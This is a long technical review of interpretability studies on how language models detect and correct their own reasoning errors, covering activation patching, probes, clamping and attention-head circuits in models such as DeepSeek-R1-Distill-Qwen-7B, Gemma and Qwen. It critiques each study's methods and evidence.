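A residual stream at layer 20 contains much more than a possible error signal, including the current token, the topic and the stage of the solution. To isolate the signal, the author took the difference in means. If h_error and h_free are the layer-20 activations in the two traces, the direction is

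v = mean(h_error) − mean(h_free), scaled to length 1: v̂ = v / ‖v‖.

The author then patched only the part of the activation that lies along this direction, a technique that we can call projection patching:

h_patched = h_receiving + [(h_source − h_receiving) · v̂] v̂.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, the gap between the two runs along v̂. The patch closes this gap and leaves everything perpendicular to v̂ as it was in the receiving run. For example, if the two activations differ by a vector of length 20 and the gap along v̂ is 8, the patch transfers 8² / 20², or 16%, of the squared difference. If that patch still recovers most of the logit difference, the remaining 84% seems to matter little for the outcome.

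The author did find that projection patching recovered most of the difference, and this is the main evidence that the signal is linear. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because a difference in means can recover the average effect even when no single feature exists. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, and d̄ the average of these differences, which is the same as v. Suppose that the later layers respond roughly linearly, so that a change d in the activation changes the outcome by g · d, with the same g for every pair. Patching the whole activation then changes the outcome by g · d̄ on average. Projection patching changes it on average by

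(d̄ · v̂)(g · v̂) = ‖d̄‖ × (g · d̄) / ‖d̄‖ = g · d̄,

which is exactly the same. This holds for any set of differences dᵢ, however little they have in common.

For example, suppose a model has two unrelated detectors. Arithmetic errors move the activation by (4, 0), misread questions move it by (0, 4), and the logit of "Wait" is the sum of the two coordinates, so either error raises it by 4. With equal numbers of each, the difference in means is (2, 2). Patching either kind of error along this direction moves the receiving activation by (2, 2) and raises the logit by 4, a recovery of 100%. The experiment would appear to have found one general error feature, but the patch puts the model in a state that neither kind of error produces.

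Reporting recovery separately for each kind of error would be more informative. If arithmetic errors moved the activation by (6, 0) and misread questions by (0, 2), recovery along the difference in means would be 120% for arithmetic errors and 40% for misread questions, but 100% for all pairs pooled. A stricter test is to calculate the direction from one kind of error and patch another kind. In the invented model, a direction calculated only from arithmetic errors recovers nothing when the question was misread, whereas the direction of a general error feature would work for both. All of the post's pairs came from altering a number, so they offer limited variety for these tests.

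The algebra assumes that later layers respond fairly uniformly to this part of the activation, and the high recovery shows that they do. Although the post mentions no separate test set, overfitting is unlikely to explain the recovery, because averaging over 21,000 pairs reduces random variation by a factor of about 145. The author lists the feature's dimension as an open question and says they have not checked whether a subspace with several dimensions would capture it better. In a distilled Llama model, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) finds a small set of features that promote or suppress "wait", with different features leading to restarts, double checks and expressions of uncertainty.

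### Direct and indirect effects on the logits

The direction v̂ points partly the same way as the unembedding vectors of "Wait", "But" and similar tokens. A token's unembedding vector is the vector in the model's final matrix that determines its logit. Anything added to the residual stream at layer 20 remains there unless a later layer cancels it, so adding v̂ raises these logits even if it affects no later component. We would learn little about how the model handles errors from a direction with only this direct effect, because almost any vector pointing towards "Wait" would do the same.

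To calculate the direct effect, one holds the outputs of all later layers fixed at their values in the receiving run. If α is the amount that the patch adds along v̂, u is the unembedding vector of "Wait" and s is the factor by which the model rescales its activations before the final matrix, then approximately

direct effect = α (u · v̂) / s, and indirect effect = total effect − direct effect.

Suppose α is 8, (u · v̂) / s is 0.1, and the patch raises the logit of "Wait" by 4 in total. The direct effect is then 0.8, or 20% of the total, and the other 3.2 comes from later layers responding to the change.

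In the post's experiment, the direct effect was not negligible, but most of the total effect came through later components. Patching the same direction at layers after 20 had less and less effect. This is consistent with the first result, because a direction that affected the logits only directly would have the same effect at any depth, provided the gap between the traces stayed the same size.

The author concludes that the direction feeds into meaningful circuits. It is fair to conclude that later layers use the direction, but it could encode something other than a record of an error. By layer 20 the model could have formed a general readiness to interrupt itself, whether or not it had detected an error, and later MLPs could turn this readiness into a higher logit for "Wait". Most of the effect would then also be indirect, so the split between direct and indirect effects can't rule out this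 explanation, although it does rule out the most trivial one.

Preliminary path patching suggested that the direction acts mainly through the gates of later MLPs. In Qwen models, each MLP computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them together, and one list acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through. The author proposes that these gates control when a correction can start, suppressing it in the middle of a sentence and allowing it at a full stop or line break. This would explain how an error signal can arise mid-sentence without the model breaking off immediately.

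The post's only evidence for this idea is that very high values of the feature made the model interrupt itself ungrammatically, and the author calls this evidence weak. A direction that promotes "Wait" at every position would have the same effect. The original pairs cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both traces always end at a break. One could instead raise the feature by the same moderate amount at breaks and mid-sentence, and compare the increases in the "Wait" logit. If the gates work as proposed, the increase should be much larger at breaks.

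### Clamping the direction while the model writes

Patching shows how an intervention changes the next token. To see how it changes a whole passage, the author clamped the direction, which means fixing the activation's projection onto v̂ at a chosen value c for as long as the model writes:

h_clamped = h + (c − h · v̂) v̂.

Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, whereas clamping adds whatever amount brings the projection to c. The high value of c was roughly the average projection in the error traces, and the low value was roughly the average in the error-free traces. All interventions were at layer 20. The write-up contrasts this with similar earlier work on how models refuse requests, where researchers intervened at all layers.

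The high value caused the unneeded corrections mentioned at the start, and the low value caused the uncorrected mistakes. The author also tried prompts outside mathematics, to check that the direction was not part of a narrow circuit for mathematical errors. One contained the false statement that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the clamped model continued without correcting it. The author calls the high setting "confusing" the model and the low setting "de-confusing" it, but warns in a footnote against taking these loaded terms too literally.

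The Tokyo example is the best evidence in the post for a general feature. The direction was calculated only from altered numbers in mathematical solutions, yet it affected how the model treated a false statement about geography. In the invented model with two unrelated detectors, a direction calculated from one kind of error would not have affected how the model handled the other. But several separate detectors could feed into one signal that starts a correction. That signal would also carry over from mathematics to geography, and suppressing it would leave every detector intact.

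The post gives two replies to a version of this objection, that the direction belongs to narrow circuitry for writing "Wait". First, the vast majority of the model's natural self-corrections begin with some form of "Wait", so any general correction mechanism should mostly act through that word. Second, suppressing the direction stopped the model from correcting the error at all, rather than making it open the correction with a different word.

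The first reply is reasonable, but it means only that the pattern is compatible with a general mechanism. The problem with the second is that models may depend on such a word to start a correction. In Tsui's experiment, adding "Wait" often made models without reasoning training repair errors that they had left alone. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B works similarly, suppressing its usual openers would prevent the correction even if the model could still detect the error. The author's choice of outcome makes this more likely. The filter selected pairs in which the logits of several openers rose together on average, so a low value may well suppress more than one of them.

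To test the post's interpretation, the researcher could keep the direction clamped low, write "Wait" by hand after the false statement about Tokyo, and let the model continue. If the model named Paris, the clamp had only prevented it from starting the correction. If it reconsidered the statement and accepted it, the clamp had affected its ability to recognise the error, as the interpretation requires.

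The high setting is similarly ambiguous. After writing "Wait", the model may confirm the previous step, or it may declare a correct step wrong and replace it. Only the replacement suggests that the clamp made the model treat correct text as mistaken, and even then the model may have made the change because it had already written "Wait". It would be useful to know how often each happens, both with the clamp and after a hand-written "Wait" without it.

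The post illustrates the effect of clamping with a few chosen examples and gives no success rates. Jia and Mu tested steering more systematically, on 11,556 continuations, using single directions taken from probes. This did not switch the model between bypassing, correcting and following an error at any layer or strength they tried. Their directions distinguished between these responses rather than between traces with and without an error, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the contrast suggests that a few striking examples are a poor guide to how reliably an intervention works.

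The strength of the intervention can also affect the result. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* reports that pushing some features too hard in the full DeepSeek-R1 made the model return to its original behaviour, and that its output became incoherent only when the researchers pushed further. The LessWrong post avoided extreme values by taking the clamps from averages. However, if those averages come from the last token of each trace, they describe the feature at sentence breaks, and applying them to every token may still push many activations outside their usual range. Clamping a random direction, with changes of the same size at each token, would show how much of the effect is specific to v̂.

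### Activity at the altered number

To see when the feature becomes active, the author plotted the projection onto v̂ along the error and error-free versions of one trace. The two diverged at token 615, the altered number, where the feature was already much more active in the error version. The gap remained large immediately afterwards and then shrank as the text went on.

The different number would change the activations at token 615 even if the model detected no error, but a large gap along v̂ is unlikely to be a coincidence. In a 3,584-dimensional space, a random direction typically captures only about one-sixtieth of the length of a given difference. Coincidences are somewhat more likely than this figure implies because real activations vary more along some directions than others. A more serious concern is that v̂ may respond to surprising tokens, since altered numbers are usually surprising.

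The tokens just after the number are better evidence, because they are identical in both traces. A gap there cannot come from the current token, so attention heads must have carried something forward from the altered number. That may be a record of a mismatch, or just the number and how unexpected it was. Replacing numbers with surprising but correct ones would help distinguish these two possibilities, provided the plot covered many traces rather than one.

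One proposed explanation for the shrinking gap is that the model catches a mistake quickly or not at all. Another is that attention heads can retrieve the information later, when the model needs it. The dataset provides little evidence about either explanation because every altered number is the last number before the cut. That number is probably close to the final token in most traces, so the direction describes the response to a recent mistake. Studying longer delays would require altering earlier numbers and letting the model write what follows.

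### An error that the model left uncorrected

The last question was whether the feature detects errors or only indicates that a correction is about to begin. The frozen text in the edited traces might block an early signal, so the author picked out places in the unedited traces where the feature was highly active. The model makes plenty of its own mistakes in those traces.

In many of these places, a mistake was followed by a line break and then "Wait", as expected. But the highest activation in the sample fell on a clear mistake that the model never corrected. The author regards this as "pretty compelling evidence" that the direction detects errors in general and that self-correction is a separate, downstream process. If so, a model can detect a mistake without mentioning it in its chain of thought, which matters to people who hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning.

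In this example, unlike the edited pairs, the model wrote the mistake itself, so an implausible number inserted by an experimenter cannot explain the activation. The token may still have been unlikely if the model was not using greedy decoding.

The missing correction is harder to interpret, because whether "Wait" appears in a sampled text depends partly on chance. If the direction measured only readiness to write "Wait", and that readiness gave the word a 40% probability at the next line break, the model would still have written something else 60% of the time, and the trace would look just like the one in the post. Checking the probability of "Wait" at that line break would test this explanation. If it was high, the example fits a readiness signal that happened not to produce the word. If it was close to zero while the feature was at its strongest, something other than readiness must have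 driven the activation, and the post's interpretation would be much more convincing.

The author acknowledges not having measured the feature's precision (the share of high activations that fall on errors) or its recall (the share of errors that produce a high activation). The highest activations the author saw in unedited text seemed to fall on errors. With more time, the author would have looked for errors that left the feature inactive and for high activations on correct text.

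Browsing a feature's highest activations reveals little about its precision or recall, because errors are rare among the tokens of a long chain of thought. In a trace of 2,000 tokens with one wrong token, a feature that exceeds some threshold on 95% of wrong tokens and 1% of all others would produce about 20 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would mark a real error. Its highest activations could still all fall on mistakes. To measure recall, someone has to mark the errors in a set of unedited traces without looking at the activations, then check how many the feature detects.

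## Finding which token positions carry the signal

The weekend experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B compared layers, but it probably patched only the last position of each trace, so it could not show where in the text the model stores information about an error before using it. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind have mapped positions and layers together in the most detail. They used a simpler setting, in which Gemma 3 27B answers trivia questions without a chain of thought. Its answers are typically one to three tokens long, which makes it easy to tell which tokens belong to the answer, which follow it and which comes just before the model's verdict.

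### Answering, judging and trying again

The task has three phases. Gemma first answers a question from TriviaQA, a large set of factual questions, and picks one of ten confidence ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The second prompt contains the question and Gemma's answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to verify the answer with a single letter, Y or N. The third prompt adds this verdict, and Gemma then states what it now believes the right answer is.

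Over 7,227 questions, accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Gemma's verdicts had a d′ of 1.67. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and 27% of those it accepted. Only about a third of the changed answers were right in both cases.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that Gemma must evaluate its finished answers using something partly separate from the signal that produced them. Gemma used greedy decoding, so that signal had already favoured each answer over every alternative, and they reason that a system judging by it alone could never find fault with the answer. The argument is too strong as stated, because even the most probable answer can have a low probability, which is a warning sign. In their data, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the model's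 stated confidence (0.74).

The results for wrong answers alone are more convincing. For these, log-probability did not predict whether Gemma would accept the answer (0.48), while stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.74). So Gemma's verdict does seem to depend on something other than the answer's log-probability.

### What a probe finds at the line break

The most interesting position is the line break directly after the answer. The activation there can depend on the question and the answer but not on the instruction to verify, which comes later. If the activation contains an evaluation of the answer, the model produced it before reading that instruction.

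Linear probes trained on this position at layer 30 of 62 predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of log-probability, stated confidence and actual correctness reached 0.908. The gap was much wider among wrong answers alone, where the probes reached 0.958 and the combination reached 0.715. A classifier given only the words and lengths of the question and answer reached 0.564.

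Predicting which revisions would succeed was much harder. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.614, meaning that it scored a successful revision above an unsuccessful one 61% of the time. Log-probability, stated confidence and verdict strength combined were at chance (0.475). The probe's result is weak support for the claim that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error.

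The result was stronger on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (0.862) and when another model supplied the wrong answers (0.81 to 0.86), although in the second case Gemma had usually answered the question correctly in the first phase. The patching experiments measured only the verdict, so there is no causal evidence yet that this activation affects whether a revision succeeds.

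### Restoring one position at a time

In the patching experiment described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues made the answer unreadable and restored one position at a time, including the last answer token. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers. Making the answer unreadable lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 in Gemma, but only from 1.44 to 0.83 in Qwen. The table shows the best layer for each position, with recovery recalculated from the published d′ values.

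| Restored position | Gemma: layer | d′ | Recovery | Qwen: layer | d′ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | 1.23 | 106% | 10 | 1.19 | 59% |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% | 15 | 1.25 | 69% |
| Last prompt token | 35 | 1.25 | 107% | 19 | 1.45 | 102% |

For the last answer token in Gemma, recovery is (1.23 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or 106%, while the paper gives about 100%. This difference is within sampling error. With 1,000 trials, the error in d′ is on the order of 0.1, or about 9 percentage points of recovery. In Qwen, the denominator is 0.61, so the same error would shift recovery by about 16 points.

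Gemma's d′ was 1.17 before any replacement, compared with 1.67 for the full set. The d′ of a random sample of 1,000 questions would rarely be that much lower, so the choice of trials or the scoring probably differed.

Qwen's verdicts remained well above chance even without a readable answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it was using the difficulty of the question, which was still intact. A model that answers "no" to hard questions will reject more wrong answers than right ones, because it gets more of the hard questions wrong. A model can therefore have a d′ above zero without checking the answer.

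As explained earlier, the method partly guarantees the high recovery at the last prompt token and, for single-token answers, at the last answer token in early layers.

The line break's curve, by contrast, must start and end at 0%, because its embedding is the same in both runs and it is not the final position. The method does not force the curve to rise in between, so the 74% at layer 30 is the most informative number in the table.

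The timing suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the end of the prompt. Restoring the last answer token becomes much less effective after layer 30, and as its effect falls, the effect of restoring the line break grows. The order is the same in Qwen, but at somewhat greater relative depths.

### Removing positions separately and together

In the ablation experiments, Kumaran and colleagues left the answer readable and replaced the activation at one position with an average. Doing this at the line break barely changed Gemma's d′. It also changed the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N, which can shift without flipping the verdict, by at most 0.90. By comparison, making the answer unreadable lowered that difference from 14.20 to −4.15.

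Replacing the last answer token, by contrast, eliminated error detection in the early and middle layers, with a d′ of −0.21 at layer 22. When the token was replaced at later layers, d′ rose quickly, to 0.44 at layer 25, 0.82 at layer 27 and 1.26 at layer 30, which is about the normal level. By layer 30 the verdict no longer depends on the last answer token, presumably because other positions already hold the necessary information. The last prompt token becomes essential later, and replacing it at layers 40 to 60 reduced d′ to 0.

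The line break's effect appears only when it is replaced together with the last answer token. At layer 27, the normal d′ is 1.20. Replacing the line break alone lowers it by at most 0.06, and replacing the last answer token alone lowers it by 0.38. If these reductions added up, replacing both would leave a d′ of about 0.76, but it leaves 0.31. At layer 28, d′ is 0.58 after replacing both, compared with 1.05 after replacing the answer token alone.

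Redundancy is the obvious explanation for why the line break is sufficient for most of the effect but not necessary. Around layer 27, later positions can get the information from either the answer token or the line break, so removing the line break does no harm. Removing the answer token does limited harm, because earlier layers have already copied much of the information to the line break. At layer 22, the model has not yet copied much of it, so removing the answer token does severe harm.

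However, the joint result has another possible explanation. Each ablation replaces an activation after a single layer, so attention heads in later layers can copy the information from the answer token to the line break again. Replacing the answer token as well would leave much less to copy. The joint deficit could then appear even if later positions get the information only from the line break, in which case the line break would matter far more than the single ablation suggests. To rule this out, one could keep the line break's activation fixed at its average through all later layers, or prevent later tokens from attending to it.

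*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an earlier paper by Kumaran and a partly different group, reports an experiment of the second kind on Gemma's confidence ratings. When no later token could attend to the line break, the rating changed in 20% of trials. In the control, blocking a single connection to the token after the line break changed the rating in about 10%. The line break therefore affects the rating, but most ratings stay the same without access to it. There is no matching result for the Y or N verdict.

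Surprisingly, the additional effect of the joint ablation disappears by layer 30, where restoring the line break works best. In a normal run, the information has probably moved to other positions by then, so removing both positions does little harm. In the run with an unreadable answer, the restored line break is the only position that holds the information, and later layers can still read from it. A patch can therefore succeed at a layer where the model no longer depends on that position in a normal run, so the peak of a recovery curve is not necessarily the layer where the model normally uses it.

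### Positions that carry information without affecting the verdict

Probes also predicted the verdict from the token after the line break and from positions further into the verification instruction. But restoring the activation at that token, or at the token nine places after the line break, recovered none of Gemma's d′ at any layer, and replacing either activation with an average changed d′ by less than 0.03.

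The probes may succeed at the next token because attention heads copy the evaluation there from the line break as part of a general summary of the preceding text, while the heads that produce the verdict get the evaluation from another position. The earlier paper on confidence found a weaker version of this pattern at the colon just before the answer. Probes there recovered a little information about the later rating, but steering, patching and ablation at that position had no effect on the rating.

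The model may still use such positions. Suppose that three tokens each hold a copy of the evaluation and that any two copies are enough to determine the verdict. Restoring any one copy in the corrupted run has no effect because one is not enough, and removing any one from the normal run has no effect because two remain.

In the original prompt for Gemma's confidence ratings, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the final position, where the model gives its rating. Blocking attention to the line break from all later tokens had an effect, but blocking it from the final position alone did not. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* suggests that the information takes several routes through the tokens in between.

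With a much shorter prompt, blocking the direct connection did change up to 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. This order matches the patching results for the verdict, but each block covered 12 neighbouring layers, so the exact layers are uncertain. The result also shows that a position's apparent importance can depend on how much text separates it from the output.

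### An evaluation or a copy of the answer

A successful patch may restore the answer itself rather than an evaluation of it. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last answer token and consider the line break a better place to isolate the evaluation. But attention heads could also copy the answer to the line break, and patching would then give the same result as if the line break carried an evaluation.

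The earlier paper tests this better, again using confidence ratings. It takes the activation at one question's line break and inserts it at another's. This should transfer useful information if the activation encodes a general level of confidence, but not if it only copies the answer, because the answer to "What is the name for a hare's nest?" does not help in judging an answer about a different subject.

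Gemma's ratings shifted towards those it gave for the question that supplied the activation. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any foreign activation causes. Swapping activations at the next token again had no comparable effect. An increase in confidence is especially hard to explain as a copied answer, because an answer to the wrong question should lower confidence.

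This is good evidence that the line break holds some kind of evaluation. It is less clear how much the verdict depends on the line break rather than on a copied answer. In the earlier paper, restoring the line break's activation at layer 25 recovered only 24.3% of the confidence rating, compared with 74% for d′, and replacing it with an average activation partly disrupted the rating. A more direct test would be to swap line-break activations between accepted and rejected answers and count how often the verdict changes.

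How well a token position scores depends on what the probe predicts. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and later decide whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the position after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but a probe at the same position predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Both probes used activations from before the model saw the instruction about abstaining. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

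Part of this gap is unavoidable, because correctness depends on facts the model may not have, and no internal signal can flag an error that follows from a false belief the model holds with confidence. But Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the answer's calibrated log-probability. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence apparently includes the model's willingness to stand by an answer, and this willingness is partly independent of the evidence for the answer.

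If the state at the line break mainly reflects Gemma's willingness to stand by its answer, "error detection" overstates what the patches restored. Gemma's verdicts are somewhat accurate, so restoring whatever determines them also restores d′, even if that state is closer to willingness than to a judgment that the answer is correct.

### From trivia answers to chains of thought

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B are not reasoning models, and each judged its answers in a new prompt that asked for a verdict, rather than while writing them. Tsui's experiments suggest that this difference matters, since models without reasoning training often corrected an error in the user's message but not the same error in their own reply. Kumaran and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning models have learned to use the same signal at intermediate points in a chain of thought to trigger backtracking, but they did not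 test this.

The closest evidence comes from the earlier paper's experiment with Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model worked through a trivia question, then received its reasoning and answer in a new prompt and rated its confidence. When the embeddings of the question, reasoning and answer were replaced with averages, restoring the line break after the response brought back much of the original rating. Replacing only the line break had no more effect than replacing only the next token.

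Probes suggest this is because the model could obtain information about the rating from several places. That information increased over the course of the reasoning and was about as easy to read from the last reasoning token as from the line break. For the same reason, removing one position at a time may miss the signal in a chain of thought of several thousand tokens. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so the researchers had to select trials from the extremes of its ratings. The experiment also concerns confidence in a finished answer rather than corrections during the reasoning.

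The Gemma results also point to a limitation of the LessWrong experiment, whose traces end at a sentence or line break. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stores an evaluation at such breaks, the same position both stores the evaluation and produces the next token, and patching cannot separate the two roles. A researcher could separate them by continuing both traces with the same few words after the break, restoring or removing the activation only at the break, and measuring the logit of "Wait" at the next place where a correction could begin.

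## Finding which attention heads check the numbers

Patching different layers and positions narrows down where a signal is, but doesn't show which numbers or statements the model compares. Attention weights help with this because they show which earlier tokens each head reads from. Two studies have used them to find heads that help a model check a number. Both rely on tasks with a format so rigid that the relevant tokens are always in a known place.

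Bertolazzi and colleagues studied four small models, none of which is a reasoning model. Each prompt contains an instruction to look for mistakes, a word problem, a short solution and the unfinished sentence "The above reasoning is", which the model completes with a word like "valid" or "invalid". A correct solution might read "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers put an error either in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). For each kind of error, they generated 6,000 pairs of prompts from each of eight templates.

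All the sums and all the wrong numbers lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and an error changes only the second digit.

### From connections to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of the connections between a model's components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. A connection runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one, and Bertolazzi and colleagues count it separately at each token position. They used attribution patching on 5,000 pairs per template to estimate how much each connection affects the verdict. They then tested a circuit of the 100 connections with the largest estimates on the remaining 1,000 pairs, and added 20 connections at a time until the circuit behaved like the full model.

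Their measure of success is faithfulness, the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = average over pairs of (D_circuit / D_model) × 100%,

where D is the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid". If D is 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, faithfulness for that pair is 75%.

The search stopped once faithfulness was between 99% and 101%, so scores near 100% follow from the stopping rule. The researchers found that 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reach that range for every model and template.

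An average score of 100% can hide large errors in opposite directions, since two pairs with scores of 60% and 140% also average 100%. Such scores can also change with the details of the test. The 0.1% is small partly because of how the prompts are built. The two prompts in a pair produce identical activations at every position before the altered digit, so no connection there can have any effect. When the error is in the final answer, those positions include the instruction, the problem and most of the solution. The circuits are still small compared with the number of connections at a single position. The largest one in Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 721 connections spread over several positions, while the model has 84,715 at each position.

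A circuit that works for one template may depend on its wording. To find the common part, Bertolazzi and colleagues compute a soft intersection. For each connection e,

f(e) = (number of template circuits that contain e) / 8,

and the soft intersection circuit keeps every connection with f(e) of at least some threshold τ. With τ = 1/8 it contains everything found in any template, and with τ = 1 only what all eight share. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a threshold of 5/8 gave a circuit of 245 connections for errors in the sum, with a faithfulness of about 100% across templates. For errors in the final answer, the 53 connections common to all eight templates were enough.

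Of those 53 connections, 49 also belong to the circuit for errors in the sum. On their own, these 49 reach a faithfulness of about 79% for errors in the sum and 83% for errors in the final answer, so the model seems to detect both kinds of error in much the same way. The evidence is weaker for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, where the circuits share only 20 connections, which reach 47%.

Most of the connections are in the middle layers at the position of the final answer, even when the error is in the sum. This suggests that the model compares the sum with the final answer, which it can only do once it reaches the final answer. It could check 5 + 8 against the written 16 earlier, as soon as it had read the 16.

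### How a repeated error escapes

The attention weights in these circuits support the second explanation. Qwen-2.5-1.5B splits 13 into two tokens, 1 and 3. Head 2 in layer 12, which is part of this model's circuit, attends from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum, but only when the two digits match. The table shows this head's attention pattern, which Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged over 5,000 prompts of each kind.

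| Sum, then final answer | Attention between first digits | Attention between second digits | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, then 13 | high | high | valid |
| 16, then 13 | high | low | invalid |
| 13, then 16 | high | low | invalid |
| 16, then 16 | high | high | invalid |

They call these consistency heads. All four models have them, along with some heads that do the opposite and attend more strongly when the numbers differ.

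In the incorrect solution "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," the head attends from each digit of the final answer to the matching digit in the equation. It does the same in a correct solution, where the 3 in the final 13 attends to the earlier 3. The operands 5 and 8 are not part of this pattern, so a model that relied on this head alone could not tell a correct solution from one that repeats the same wrong answer.

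The models do have great difficulty with repeated errors. The percentages below are averages over the templates. A pair counts as correct only if the model rejects the version with the error and accepts the version without it.

| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
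| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Guessing "valid" or "invalid" at random would score 25%. Three of the models score lower than this on repeated errors, which suggests that they usually call both versions valid. The mathematical version of Qwen is the most striking case, because its near-perfect scores in the first two columns would normally suggest that it can check addition.

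### Patching the consistency heads

To test whether these heads affect the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran each model on prompts with a repeated error and replaced the attention weights of a few consistency heads. The new weights came from prompts with an error only in the sum, where the two numbers disagree. They patched six heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, all in layers 12 and 13, six in Llama, five in Phi-3-Mini and two in Qwen-2.5-Math. Accuracy improved significantly in all four models. They contrast this with patching the same number of randomly chosen heads.

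The control could have been stricter. It used only one random set of heads per model, spread across the network. For Qwen-2.5-Math, the two random heads are in layer 4 and layer 27, the last layer, where a patch has almost no later computation to affect. Ordinary heads from layers 12 and 13 would have made a fairer comparison, because patching them can influence as many later layers as patching the consistency heads.

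The strength of the patch is a bigger problem. Bertolazzi and colleagues multiplied the copied attention weights by a factor between 3.1 and 3.4, depending on the model. The weights at each position normally add up to 1, so this more than tripled the total in the patched heads. The experiment therefore shows that amplified consistency heads can change the verdict, but not how much they contribute at normal strength.

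The patch gives the model the attention pattern of two numbers that disagree, and the model then rejects the solution. It would presumably reject a correct solution after the same patch, so the higher accuracy also does not mean that the model got better at recognising errors.

### The sum arrives too late

All four models predict the correct result every time when given the equation from any of the prompts. Since they can do the addition, their failure to notice that 5 + 8 is not 16 must have another cause, which Bertolazzi and colleagues argue is timing.

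The researchers also searched for the circuit that computes the sum, using pairs of prompts that stop at the equals sign, such as "5 + 8 =" and "3 + 9 =", and found it mostly in the higher layers. They then trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the residual stream when the text contained a repeated error. The probes were almost perfect in the upper layers but mostly failed in the lower ones. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 therefore operate before the correct sum is available. Within a single forward pass, a head in layer 12 cannot use anything that the model computes in layer 22, at any position.

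However, the architecture allows a later check. For example, a head in layer 24 could compare the computed 13 with the written 16. The models apparently have not learned to do this reliably, perhaps because comparing two written numbers works well enough on most of their training text.

The differences between models offer little further evidence. Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors and had significant probe accuracy in its middle layers, which fits the explanation. But Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest, also had moderate accuracy there, according to one of the paper's captions.

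Bertolazzi and colleagues ran a more direct test by supplying the missing information. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they added the layer 22 residual stream at the first digit of the written sum to the layer 1 residual stream at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is predicting the second, so its upper layers should represent the correct second digit, 3. The intervention adds this information where the text has a 6, early enough for the consistency heads to use it.

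Accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, which must mean percentage points because it started at 12.4%. Accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall much. The same kind of intervention produced large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini but only a modest one in Llama.

This experiment is more convincing than the head patching. If the researchers intervened on both prompts in each pair, the improvement could not have come from just making the model say "invalid" more often, because the model also had to accept the correct version. The result suggests that these models would catch most repeated errors if the sum were available earlier, but it does not show whether larger models have the same limitation. Bertolazzi and colleagues limit the explanation to "smaller-sized LLMs" in the published abstract, whereas the preprint referred to current models in general.

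### A model trained to check against a target

The models in that study gave a verdict because the prompt asked for one. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that judges its own attempts as it goes along. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model without instruction tuning, with the reinforcement learning recipe of DeepSeek-R1-Zero on CountDown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

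Reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied, which helped here. The trained model always lists its attempts one after another and labels each one. For the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it labels several attempts "(not 28)" before writing "40 * 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28 (this works)". Lee and colleagues could therefore examine the activations just before "this" or "not" in thousands of solutions.

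The label depends only on whether the last number equals the target, not on whether the attempt contains a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the numbers are 3, 87 and 38 and the target is 46. The model's first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, is a solution, but the model works out 87 − 38 as 116, arrives at 113 and writes "(not 46)". The label is correct for 113, but the arithmetic mistake goes unnoticed.

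### Vectors for success and failure

Lee and colleagues approached the mechanism from both ends, starting with the later layers. They trained a probe at each layer to tell whether the model had found a solution, and after the first few layers its accuracy was usually above 90%. They then used the probes to search the MLPs. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …,

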